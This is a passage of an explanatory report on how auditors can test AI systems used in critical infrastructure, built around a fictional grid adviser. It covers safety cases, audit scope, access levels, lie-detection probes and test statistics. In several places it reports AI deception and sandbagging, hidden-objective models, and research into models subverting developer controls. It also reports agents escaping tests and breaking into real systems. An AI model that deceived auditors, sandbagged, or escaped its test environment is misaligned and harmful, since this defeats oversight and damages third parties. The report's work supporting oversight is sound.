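Norvale can combine its claims in a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. The main claim might be that the adviser makes the network no more dangerous than it was before. The four claims in the table support this one, and test results, drill records and maintenance logs support those four. Norvale also has to explain why the four claims are enough. If nobody has considered what happens when the vendor updates the model during a storm, the argument has a gap, however good the evidence for the rest.

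Safety cases are well established in some industries. Britain has required them for offshore oil and gas installations since the 1990s, after the fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people. Unlike a certificate or a test score, a safety case sets out the reasoning, so an outsider can look for weak steps.

The best-known weakness of safety cases is that the author is trying to show the system is safe and so tends to look for evidence that it is. In 2006 a Nimrod, a British military surveillance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had prepared a safety case for the Nimrod fleet a few years earlier but had left about 40% of the hazards open. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that people had widely assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown successfully for decades,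 and that this assumption had undermined the work.

The usual remedy is to have an outsider look for reasons why the case might be wrong, but an outsider who is only asked to approve a document may do little more than that. The Nimrod safety case had an independent adviser, the defence company QinetiQ, and Haddon-Cave criticised QinetiQ for endorsing the work without checking it properly.

Norvale could give its challenger a more demanding job. The challenger could list hazards before seeing Norvale's list, design some of the drills, and record every objection along with Norvale's answer. It would help if someone other than Norvale chose and paid the challenger, for the same reasons this helped with pollution auditors in Gujarat.

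### What different sectors require

Aviation has the most developed rules for auditing whole systems. According to Davis and colleagues, integration audits in aerospace date from the 1960s and are now mandatory for all aircraft. They require independent external auditors, a traceable process that follows a standard, and tests at the level where a fault could occur, so a possible fault in the whole system requires a test of the whole system. These rules did not prevent the 737 MAX crashes. The EU's aviation safety agency has started to adapt its rules to AI, and in November 2025 it proposed detailed requirements for AI systems that assist people or work alongside them.

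Nuclear regulators already expect operators to make a detailed argument for safety. In Britain, a nuclear site's licence requires a safety case, so any AI system that affects safety would have to be covered by it. In 2024, the American, British and Canadian regulators published joint principles that sort uses of AI by how autonomous the system is and how serious a failure would be. Norvale's adviser would rank low on autonomy, but its failures could still be serious.

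UL 4600 is the main American standard for driverless-car safety cases. It requires an independent assessment, but the assessor can work for the company if the role is sufficiently independent. Some developers have gone further and hired outside certification firms to audit their safety programmes. UL 4600 sets no maximum crash rate. An auditor can confirm that a safety case covers the required topics and has evidence for each, but someone else has to decide how safe the car must be.

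Britain relies on guidance for AI in electricity. *Ethical AI use in the energy sector* (2026), from the energy regulator Ofgem, refers to an independent review of AI in electricity networks that called for clear accountability, proportionate assurance and effective oversight. Ofgem describes its own document as good practice guidance and encourages the sector to adopt it, so a company could ignore it without breaking any new rule. Ofgem's *AI Reg Lab High level findings for licensees and stakeholders* (2026) favours "human-led, AI-assisted" decisions. Norvale could describe its control room that way, but only the drills would show whether staff lead the decisions or just approve them.

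The trade association Energy UK (2025) asked whether an earlier draft of Ofgem's guidance applied to the whole supply chain or only to companies with a licence. This matters for a system like Norvale's because the firm that built the adviser may not need a licence. Ofgem now addresses the guidance to industry stakeholders in general, but the guidance is voluntary, so Ofgem can't use it to compel a software supplier to cooperate with an audit.

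The United States is at an earlier stage. *Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure Profile* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) sets out plans by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) for guidance that would cover every infrastructure sector. The guidance is meant to help operators tell developers and suppliers what they require. It will address fail-safe operation, rigorous testing and graceful degradation, in which a system under strain loses functions gradually instead of collapsing. The document is a concept note, published in April 2026 to launch the work, and contains no thresholds that an auditor could apply.

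Water companies have even less guidance specific to them. WaterISAC's *CISA and Partners Publish Guidance on the Principles for the Secure Integration* (2025) passed the CISA guidance on to the water sector the day after its release. NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2026), a draft open for comment until the end of November, adds an introduction to water and wastewater systems, but none of the changes NIST lists concerns AI.

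US agencies have assessed the risks of AI in each critical infrastructure sector, but an auditor can't tell from these assessments which hazards deserve the most testing. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in December 2024 that none of the assessments fully measured both how likely each harm was and how severe it would be.

### How a narrow scope decides the result

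Suppose that Norvale's adviser makes 19,000 of its 20,000 yearly recommendations in ordinary weather, when 1 in 2,000 is unsafe. It makes the other 1,000 during storms, when 1 in 100 is unsafe. Three honest auditors could measure these rates perfectly and still reach different conclusions:

- An auditor whose scope excludes storms finds an error rate of half the limit, and the adviser passes comfortably.
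- An auditor who covers the whole year finds about 19.5 unsafe recommendations in 20,000, and the adviser just passes.
- An auditor who applies the limit to storms separately finds an error rate ten times too high, and the adviser fails.

The third result is the most useful to Norvale's customers, because the control room is busiest during storms and mistakes are hardest to correct then. A company that wanted a clean report could get one by asking for the first scope, without hiding data or pressuring anyone. It might even have a respectable reason for that choice, such as the difficulty of staging a realistic storm.

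An audit's scope can also be too narrow because the auditors lack access. Davis and colleagues describe an audit of Pymetrics, a hiring platform, in which the auditors examined only one product because they could not access the company's other tools. In an audit of AI development at the drug company AstraZeneca, outside partners had supplied some of the data and models, which limited what the company and its auditors could examine. Norvale would have the same problem if its vendor refused to take part.

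Existing audits can leave a similar gap. A security standard called CIP-010 requires American grid companies to keep a record of the approved configuration of important computer systems. Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Management for Utilities* warns that a vendor's model update can change how an AI tool behaves without altering anything in that record. The update might never trigger the company's procedure for approving changes. Ampyx Cyber is a consultancy that sells advice on such problems, but the concern is plausible, especially where the model runs on the vendor's computers. An auditor could correctly find that a company complied with CIP-010 while its staff were taking advice from a model that nobody there had tested.

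Another way to narrow the scope is to argue that a tool only gives advice. The CISA guidance states that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" for operational technology. An assistant that ranks alarms may not formally make decisions, but it affects which alarms staff look at first. If it puts an important alarm at the bottom of the list, they may find it too late. An auditor who accepted the argument would leave the tool's main danger out of the audit.

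Auditors can't test everything, so the audit report should list each exclusion, who asked for it, why, and how it limits the conclusion. If Norvale's auditor has to leave out storms, the finding should be that the adviser met its threshold in ordinary weather, and Norvale should include that qualification wherever it quotes the result.

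## Agreeing what the auditors may see

Once Norvale and its auditor have settled the scope, they have to agree what the auditor may look at. An auditor who can only send the adviser practice problems and read its recommendations has black-box access. White-box access also lets the auditor inspect the model's internal workings. Norvale's auditor will need more than either kind of access, because much of the evidence is in log files, maintenance records and the memories of control-room staff.

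### Kinds of access

The table below uses Norvale's adviser as the example. Activations are the numbers a model computes at each layer between its input and its answer.

| Access | What the auditor can establish | What stays uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | How the adviser responds to storms, frozen sensors and other problems the auditor invents | Why it responds that way, and whether the control room uses the same version |
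| Output probabilities | How confident the model is in each recommendation, and whether its confidence drops when readings are bad | Whether staff see the confidence figure or act on it |
| Internal activations | Whether the model relies on something irrelevant, or holds information that its answers leave out | How far to trust the methods for reading activations, which are still immature |
| Training data | Whether the examples include storms, and whether they overlap with the test cases | How well the model learned from them |
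| Design documents | What the vendor intended, and which hazards it considered | Whether the finished system matches the documents |
| Operating logs | What the adviser recommended on real nights, and what staff did next | Anything the system did not record |
| Incident records | What has already gone wrong, and whether anyone fixed it | Near misses that nobody reported |
| Staff interviews | How people really use the adviser, and which rules they ignore | How common the problems they describe are |
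| Site visits | Whether the screens, staffing and manual equipment match the paperwork | What happens when no auditor is there |

Many frontier models also write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says that several outside organisations could read this reasoning directly. This helped them look for sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly on a test, because the signs might not be visible anywhere else. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of the AI agents that developers use internally.

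It also matters who supplies the evidence. When METR reviewed Anthropic's 2025 pilot risk report, the company provided existing internal documents, written answers to METR's questions, and interviews with key employees. METR could check the interviews against the documents for contradictions. But all of this came from Anthropic, and an auditor in that position can't easily tell what is missing. It is harder for a company to choose which logs an auditor sees when the auditor extracts them without its help.

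Incident records are easy to overlook because the law may not require the company to show them to anyone. In 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) point out in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that California's SB 53 did not require this incident to be reported. The law covers a narrow set of incidents involving death, injury or catastrophic risk, and only when the model's behaviour occurs outside an evaluation.

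Even when auditors can be given access, they sometimes lack the equipment to use it. Before releasing its open model gpt-oss, OpenAI retrained a copy to be as dangerous as possible, to estimate what a criminal could do with it. Few outsiders could have repeated such a large experiment, so OpenAI asked outside reviewers to assess its methods and results. It changed the experiment in response and published its reasons for rejecting some of their suggestions. A review like this can find flaws in the design, but the reviewers still have to trust that the company ran the experiment as described.

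### Is black-box access enough?

Casper, Ezell and colleagues opened the current debate with *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024). They argue that an auditor who can only query a model can't try every input, so may miss rare failures, and can only guess at the causes of the failures found. With white-box access, the auditor can calculate which changes to an input would push the model hardest towards a failure, and can retrain a copy to see whether a dangerous ability emerges easily. They also call for "outside-the-box" access to materials such as training data, code and the developer's own test results, which help an auditor decide where to look.

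Marks, Treutlein and colleagues provided some support for this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and challenged four teams to find it. The three teams that had the model's weights and training data succeeded. The fourth could only send queries, and it failed. But one failure is weak evidence, and because the successful teams had both the weights and the training data, it's hard to know which mattered more. Goyal and colleagues also cite a comparison of lie detectors in which white-box methods did only slightly better than black-box ones.

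Brundage and colleagues tie access to how strong a conclusion the auditor may draw. They propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of frontier developers:

| Level | Access and reliance on the company | What the auditor may conclude | Feasible now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The best of current practice, with heavy reliance on information from the company | Mainly whether a particular system has certain properties | Yes |
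| AAL-2 | More non-public information and less reliance on the company's statements | How well the company manages risk as a whole, as well as in single systems | A near-term goal |
| AAL-3 | Access to the full range of relevant systems and processes, with few assumptions taken on trust | Company-wide conclusions with more confidence than at AAL-2 | No |
| AAL-4 | Enough to check the company's account without trusting it | That the company has not deceived the auditor about anything important | No |

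Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for frontier AI and AAL-2 for the most advanced developers. AAL-4 is very demanding. An auditor would have to be sure, for example, that the company wasn't running a powerful model it had never mentioned. They want companies to pay for research and pilot audits that would make the top two levels possible.

Having little time also limits what auditors can conclude. After the Hugging Face break-in, three METR researchers investigated for six days at OpenAI's offices. According to Goyal and colleagues, they had to keep to seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved. Investigators working on those terms can explain part of one incident, but they can't establish whether OpenAI generally controls its agents well.

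### An experiment on access, data and computing

Auditors usually ask for more access than companies offer, but neither side has had much evidence of how much difference the extra access makes. Goyal and colleagues simulated three kinds of audit, varying the auditor's access to the model, amount of data (queries or transcripts), and computing power.

The researchers used a small neural network, called a probe, to represent the auditor. They trained it on examples with known answers, scored it on new ones, and used its size as the measure of computing power. At the lowest level of access, the probe received only the model's answer. The researchers then added the raw score or word probabilities behind the answer, and then the model's internal layers one at a time, starting nearest the output.

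One of the simulated audits estimated a fairness gap, which is the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups:

*gap = | average prediction for group A − average prediction for group B |*

If a hiring model accepts 60% of men and 45% of women, the gap between the two rates is 0.15. The researchers trained 1,650 small yes-or-no models on artificial data, with gaps of many sizes, and let the probe see between 4 and 100 answers at a time. They scored the probe by its mean absolute error, the average distance between its estimate and the true gap. Larger probes cut the error by 0.02 to 0.10. More queries cut it by 0.04 to 0.10 when the probe was fairly large, but more access to the model cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the gap is a property of the model's answers, so an auditor who collects enough of them has little reason to look inside the model.

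Access mattered much more for catching falsified answers. In this simulation, a dishonest developer answers a query with the model's response to a different input. To make the swap hard to spot, the researchers picked a similar input that produced the opposite answer with about the same confidence. They used 1,500 small models and measured detection by AUROC, the probability that the probe rates a random falsified response as more suspicious than a random honest one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

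The probe scored about 0.50 with the yes-or-no answers alone, however much data or computing it had, because a bare "yes" contains no information about the input that produced it. On average, the raw score added 0.08, the layer nearest the output 0.06, and the layer nearest the input another 0.05, bringing the probe's score to roughly 0.69. Beyond about 100 queries per model, more data made little difference. Norvale's auditor should worry about a related trick that the experiment didn't cover, in which the vendor answers test queries with a better version of the adviser than the one it sold.

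The lie-detection audit is the closest of the three to work on frontier models. It used transcripts from four openly available language models, made by Mistral, Google, Meta and Alibaba. In each transcript, a user asks whether a statement is true, and separate instructions tell the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive. The probe received the question and the reply but not the instructions. These were the AUROC scores:

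| | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| No internal layers | about 0.73 | 0.90 |
| One internal layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

An auditor with access to one internal layer and 100 transcripts did slightly better than one with 3,000 transcripts and no internal layers. The layer nearest the output provided nearly all of the benefit, and each deeper layer added 0.01 or less. With 3,000 transcripts, a probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035. Full access added 0.21 for Mistral's model but only 0.08 for Google's, because the probe could already detect most of the Google model's lies from the text.

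An auditor can use these results to estimate roughly how many more transcripts would make up for seeing fewer internal layers. If a developer won't reveal any layers, the auditor could ask for thirty times as many transcripts and lose only 0.02. That arrangement would suit both sides if the lies in a real audit resembled the ones in the experiment.

The researchers also tried the probes on other kinds of lies, such as a model denying that it knows something when a user has said they want to cause harm. With the most data and full access, the average score fell from 0.99 on familiar lies to 0.67 on unfamiliar ones. For lies in which a model changes its answer because the truthful one might do harm, the probes scored 0.49 on the Meta model and 0.47 on the Mistral model. More access or data sometimes made the results worse, perhaps because the probe had learned quirks of the lies in its training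 examples. Even if a company gave an auditor full white-box access, the auditor might have no reliable way to tell whether the model was lying.

Even a high AUROC can mislead when lies are rare. Suppose a detector catches 90% of lies and wrongly flags 5% of honest replies. If 100 of 100,000 replies are lies, it flags 90 lies and 4,995 honest replies, so fewer than 2% of the replies it flags are lies. The auditor would need a lot of time to rule out the false alarms.

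The simulations also made the auditor's job easier than usual. The researchers could train the probe on known right answers, but a real auditor rarely has thousands of confirmed lies from the model being audited. Their charts of how the resources trade off use the best of 64 runs on the test data, and a real auditor would not know which run was best. But a skilled auditor might do better than the probe by choosing each query based on the last answer. Two of the three tasks used tiny models, and none involved logs, interviews or site visits, which would provide much of the evidence at Norvale.

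### What embedded assessors can see

Anthropic and OpenAI have both let outside assessors into the company, but on quite different terms. At Anthropic, six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and internal tools roughly equal to those of its own risk-assessment teams, according to the Ukrainian news article *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026). Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with the team as they would with colleagues. It cannot veto METR's reports but can require redactions in certain categories.

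When it announced its partnership with Accenture, Anthropic said that embedded evaluators can watch a model develop during training and follow the decisions about how to build and use it. An evaluator who receives only the finished model has to reconstruct this from documents.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also promised "employee-like access" in September 2026, but the programme the company announced in November is narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire.

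Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months to investigate whether models try to subvert their developers' controls during training, testing or internal use, and whether the models' reasoning would reveal such attempts. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes the access terms. In the first stage, Apollo gets access to selected models, including unreleased ones, along with relevant training data, test results and monitoring records, and to researchers who can explain them.

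Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has six weeks from early December to assess OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* lists what its staff may see: a handful of models, at least one of them internal, with their raw reasoning, many past transcripts, and safety case documents. OpenAI has to approve each staff member, and they work on site using OpenAI's devices. Transluce says this access is not comparable to an employee's.

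The other two assessors have more specialised jobs. METR is studying OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for good results. METR can sample intermediate versions of the model and monitoring records, and set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire will analyse how models work internally, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work, and it does seem closer to consulting than to an external audit.

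Critics have focused on the limits on talking to staff. If an OpenAI employee not on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list, that embedded evaluation has no standards yet, and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

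Von Arx is right about the list, because if the auditee chooses whom the auditor interviews, an employee with bad news may never meet the auditor. The case for access to Slack is less clear, since a full archive would include private conversations and unrelated business. An auditor could instead search only the channels of the projects under review.

Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. This protects OpenAI from having office gossip published, but it also means that interviews are most useful for helping Apollo find relevant documents.

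OpenAI's terms have improved in some respects. Sample contract clauses OpenAI published in 2025 made the terms of the contract itself confidential, so testers might have been unable to tell readers what they weren't allowed to see. Apollo Research now has the right to explain the conditions and limits of its work. Transluce will publish which requests for further access OpenAI approved or declined, and can take disputes to OpenAI's executives and then to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

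OpenAI still decides those requests. Its pilots with Apollo and Transluce end after a fixed period, and no law obliges it to renew them. Anthropic can likewise end METR's access, as Gyges complained. Assessors could quit in protest, which would embarrass the company but leave their work unfinished.

Anthropic has compared its arrangement to regulators' practice of placing resident examiners in the largest banks. The daily work may be similar, but the legal position is very different. Examiners of American national banks have a legal right to examine all of a bank's affairs and question its officers under oath, and obstructing them is a federal crime. A bank can't end an examination over questions it dislikes, and the regulator can order it to change its practices.

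Regulators with legal powers may not use them in time. The Federal Reserve's review of the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank in 2023 found that its supervisors had identified weaknesses but not done enough to make the bank fix them quickly. Bank examiners' reports are also normally confidential, whereas METR publishes its conclusions. A better model for AI might combine an examiner's right of entry with METR's freedom to publish.

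### Trade secrets, personal data and security

Companies have real reasons to restrict access. A frontier developer's training methods may be worth billions of dollars to a competitor. In a letter to a House of Commons committee, White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused to supply information that the company had removed from METR's autumn report. White wrote that the information was commercially sensitive and could accelerate other developers, but accepted that withholding the information makes METR's work hard for others to verify.

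However, Anthropic had already let METR see that information. The danger White described comes from passing it on, which is more a reason to control what auditors share than to deny them access. Black-box access also carries risks. Goyal and colleagues point out that people have used ordinary queries to work out a model's characteristics, extract training data and train imitations.

Personal data is a bigger problem in a hospital than at Norvale. An auditor who wants to know whether an AI system misses tumours in older women may need real patients' scans, ages and diagnoses. But hospitals already share such records with outsiders. US health privacy law, for instance, lets a hospital give records to a firm that assesses the quality of its care, under a contract that requires the firm to protect them. The auditor can often work with records without names, or send the hospital a program to run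 and receive only the totals.

Security is the strongest objection to auditor access in critical infrastructure. Norvale's auditor might learn which substation would cause the widest blackout if it failed, and an attacker who couldn't break into Norvale might try the auditor. Attackers do target evaluators. METR reported two security incidents in 2026, in which attackers stole a key that gave access to public models and later probed METR's systems for weaknesses. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

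A careless test can also do damage. OpenAI describes an outside cybersecurity evaluation in which its models were supposed to attack a simulated network with no internet connection, but a configuration mistake gave them internet access. The made-up target happened to share its name with a real website, and a model broke into that site. Norvale's auditor should therefore run risky tests on a simulator or a disconnected copy, and have read-only access to the live network.

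On-site review addresses many of these concerns. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only part of the audit team, on the company's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. They also suggest using AI to summarise or analyse material that is too sensitive to share directly. That could work for searching a million log entries, but the auditor would have to test the tool first, particularly if the auditee supplied it.

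Statistical agencies have long used secure rooms for a similar purpose. Approved researchers analyse confidential records on the agency's computers, and staff check the results before releasing them. An audit would need a different arrangement for that check, because an auditee that inspects every note can learn the findings early and argue that the unfavourable ones are confidential. If the auditors use the auditee's machines, the auditee may also be able to see which files they open. An independent security officer could run the room and withhold the access logs from the auditee.

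Vetting staff is already routine in some sectors. American grid companies must run background checks on people, including contractors, before giving them access to their most important computer systems. Norvale could reasonably insist on the same for its auditors. A general right to reject individuals is riskier, since a company could use it to keep out its toughest critics. Transluce agreed that OpenAI could screen its staff for security, confidentiality and conflict-of-interest issues.

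Auditors need protection as well. Breaking into a computer without permission can be a crime in the United States, and an evaluator who attacks a model may violate the developer's terms of use. Since 2022, the Justice Department has told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research, but a company can still sue researchers or close their accounts. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues asked the major developers to promise not to take either step against people who test their models in good faith.

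Brundage and colleagues support legal protection of this kind, known as a safe harbour, if auditors follow established good practice and the protection is drafted so that nobody escapes liability for real harm. An auditor with a contract needs this protection less than an uninvited researcher, but may still need some, because Norvale can permit tests on its own network but may have no right to permit an attack on its vendor's software.

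### Access clauses for the contract

Norvale's contract with its auditor, together with a matching agreement with the vendor, should settle these questions before the work starts. It needs clauses on at least the following:

- For each of the four claims about the adviser, the contract lists the evidence the auditor will receive. For the claim about staff, this might be two years of recommendations, a record of what staff did with each one, and every incident report from the control room.
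- The vendor supplies the exact model version that Norvale uses, and lets the auditor compare its answers with those in the control-room logs. If the vendor withholds the model's internal workings, it provides more queries and transcripts in exchange, and the auditor lists the conclusions that this cannot support.
- The auditor chooses whom to interview and can do so without a manager present. Staff may approach the auditor directly, and Norvale may not punish them for it.
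- The auditor can ask for more access as the work goes on. Norvale answers within five working days and gives written reasons for any refusal, which the auditor can take to the regulator. A delay beyond the deadline counts as a refusal.
- Norvale may reject a member of the audit team only for a stated security risk or conflict of interest. Sensitive material stays in a secure room, and nobody at Norvale monitors the auditor's searches or reads the auditor's notes.
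- Norvale and the vendor promise not to sue the auditor or suspend its accounts for tests within the agreed limits. The auditor agrees to stop immediately if a test affects the live network.
- The auditor may tell readers what it asked to see, what it received and how any refusal affected its conclusions, without revealing the confidential material itself.
- Either side can end the audit early only by giving written reasons to the regulator. The auditor keeps its working papers under the same security rules, and may disclose that the audit ended and which claims it had not finished testing.

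## Gathering evidence and testing the system

With the scope and access terms agreed, it makes sense for Norvale's auditor to begin with documents and interviews, which are cheap and help the auditor decide where to look, before running expensive tests. Each method can mislead in a different way, so a finding is more reliable when two methods support it.

### Documents and interviews

Documents can show that Norvale has a procedure for rejecting advice, that a manager approved the current version of the adviser, and that someone investigated last winter's near miss. They can also contradict each other. If the vendor's release notes date an update to March and Norvale's change record dates it to June, the control room may have spent three months using a version nobody there had approved. However, a procedure only describes how people should work, and a complete set of training certificates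 doesn't prove that staff can still run the network by hand.

Auditors can fill some gaps by asking for written assurances. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes an "assurance checklist" that OpenAI answered before the release of GPT-5. The answers made METR more confident that its measurements weren't misleading. Direct questions make it harder for a company to mislead by omission, though auditors still rely on the company to answer truthfully.

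Staff know things that no document contains, such as which alarms everyone ignores. In an interview, they may hold back for fear of their managers, or they may be sincerely wrong. METR ran a randomised trial in which experienced software developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI tools, yet believed the tools were making them faster. Those tools date from early 2025 and newer ones may well save time, but the developers' mistake is a good reason to check what people report against measurements. The auditor will also learn more by asking about particular events than by asking for general opinions. If an engineer describes the last recommendation they rejected, the auditor can look it up in the logs.

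### Sampling the logs

Norvale's adviser makes 20,000 recommendations a year, too many for the auditor to study individually. Suppose staff must confirm that no repair crew is on a line before they accept a recommendation about it, and that they broke this rule in 1% of logged decisions. Each randomly chosen log then has a 99% chance of being clean, and the chance that 300 of them include at least one violation is:

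*1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95*

A random sample of 300 logged decisions with no violations is good evidence that staff break a rule less than 1% of the time, but weak evidence that they break it much less often than that. If they broke it in 0.1% of decisions, a sample of 300 would contain a violation only 26% of the time.

The calculation fails if Norvale chooses the logs. Of the 200 violations in a year, suppose 181 happened during storms and 19 in ordinary weather, when the adviser makes 19,000 of its recommendations. If Norvale provides only the ordinary-weather logs, the violation rate in those logs is 0.1%, and the auditor's chance of finding a violation falls from 95% to 26%. If Norvale picks all 300 itself, the chance could be zero. This can happen without dishonesty, because a manager who wants to be helpful will probably choose complete, well-documented cases, and people tend to document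 rushed decisions badly.

It also fails if violations come in clusters. Suppose one shift in a hundred has a supervisor who waives the rule for the whole night. An auditor who picks ten shifts at random and reads 30 logs from each has 300 logs but only ten chances of picking one of those shifts. The probability of finding a violation is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or just under 10%.

The auditor should draw the sample from a full index of decisions, spread it over many shifts and include extra cases from storms. The auditor should also check the index, for example against the switches' own records of each operation. Even with a perfect sample, the auditor may learn from a log that someone clicked "accept" after four seconds, but not whether they had read the advice.

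### Replaying past cases

In a replay, the auditor feeds the adviser the sensor readings from past faults and compares its recommendations with what happened. This provides thousands of real cases, including old storms, at no risk to the network. But the record contains only the results of what staff did. If the adviser recommends opening a different switch, the auditor has to estimate what would have followed. The adviser may also have learned from the same cases during training, so a good score could reflect memory.

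A replay can also mislead because of how the auditor defines and counts success. The best-documented example comes from a model that scores each hospital patient's risk of developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic Systems, which makes hospital record-keeping software, released the model in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an outside validation using the records of 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients.

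Epic had reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis model, but the researchers found 0.63, not far above the 0.5 expected from chance. According to the newsletter Patient Safety Solutions, the model raised alerts for 18% of all patients but missed 67% of those with sepsis, and only 12% of the patients it flagged had the condition.

One of the researchers explained in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's results differed from theirs because the two sides had defined sepsis differently, not because Epic had miscalculated. Epic relied on billing codes, which the researchers considered imprecise and of little clinical use. The model also treated an order for antibiotics as a warning sign, so some of its successes may have come after a doctor had already suspected an infection.

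Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which hospitals can adjust using their own past records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested this version on 227,091 patient visits at four American health systems. Its AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.92, in line with Epic's figures of 0.83 to 0.86, and it outperformed the first version at every site.

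The new version still produces many false alarms. When the researchers set it to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. The score needed to reach that 60% ranged from 14 at one health system to 37 at another, so a hospital that copied a neighbour's setting could get a very different result. The researchers followed Epic's advice to ignore scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count was available. This excluded 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, so the AUROC figures don't cover those patients. By August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version, but more than 100 organisations still had the first.

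The unit of counting can matter as much as the definition. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, scored the second version in two ways on the same 31,951 hospital stays. The usual method, which uses only each patient's highest score before sepsis began, gave an AUROC of 0.86. Counting every prediction gave 0.62. Nurses and doctors have to deal with every alert, so the lower figure is closer to their experience. If Norvale's auditor counted a storm as a success whenever the adviser made one good recommendation during it, the result would overstate the adviser's performance in the same way.

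### Simulating rare events

Some dangers are too rare to appear in the logs and too serious to wait for. In a simulator, the auditor can stage a thousand ice storms in a night, and can work out how much a run without failures proves. If the adviser fails with probability *p*, the chance that it gets through *n* independent trials without failing is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean run:

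*95% upper bound on the failure rate ≈ 3 ÷ number of clean trials*

If a system completes n independent trials without a failure, an auditor can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. To show that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000, the auditor therefore needs about 30,000 trials without a failure. A single failure raises the number of trials needed by more than half.

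| Failure rate to rule out | Example at Norvale | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Staff accept unsafe advice in a drill | 60 | 95 |
| 1% | The adviser responds too late to a faulty sensor | 300 | 475 |
| 1 in 1,000 | A recommendation would overload equipment | 3,000 | 4,750 |
| 1 in 10,000 | A recommendation would endanger a repair crew | 30,000 | 47,500 |

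Norvale claims that the adviser will never endanger repair crews, and no number of trials can prove that. Even if only 1 in 10,000 recommendations endangered a crew, there would be two a year. For this hazard, Norvale would do better to add a simple interlock that blocks any command affecting a line under repair, and have the auditor test it.

The auditor has to set the number of trials in advance, because a tester who can stop at any time can stop after a lucky streak. If the system fails and the vendor repairs it, the count should start again, because the earlier trials tested a different version.

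These numbers also assume that the trials are independent and resemble real operations. Suppose the 30,000 trials consist of 300 storms with 100 slight variations of each. An adviser that handles one version of a storm will probably handle the other 99. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, borrow a formula from survey statistics that estimates how many independent cases such a set is worth. In its version for groups of equal size, it is:

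*effective number of trials = total trials ÷ (1 + (group size − 1) × correlation)*

With groups of 100 and a correlation of 0.5, the 30,000 trials provide about as much information as 594 independent trials. The upper bound is then roughly 1 in 200, about fifty times higher than it seemed. If the vendor supplies the scenarios, it could choose 30,000 situations that the adviser is known to handle. The result would be calculated correctly but apply only to those situations.

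A simulator contains only the problems its designers thought of. A simulated sensor may just stop working, for example, while a real one might become gradually less accurate for a week before anyone notices. The auditor can add faults from other companies' incident reports and ask control-room staff to devise their own storm scenarios.

Tests can also do damage if the simulation isn't isolated from the real world. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, gave AI agents internet access during a cybersecurity test in 2026, and in a few runs the agents acted against real people. AISI paused its riskiest tests of this kind. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute has since tightened control of internet access, begun to monitor tests in real time, and reconsidered how it designs them.

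### Running the adviser beside the existing system

In a silent trial, the adviser receives live data and records its recommendations, but staff don't see them and run the network as before. This tests the current version with real sensors, delays and weather, so nobody has to guess what the inputs will look like, as they would in a simulation.

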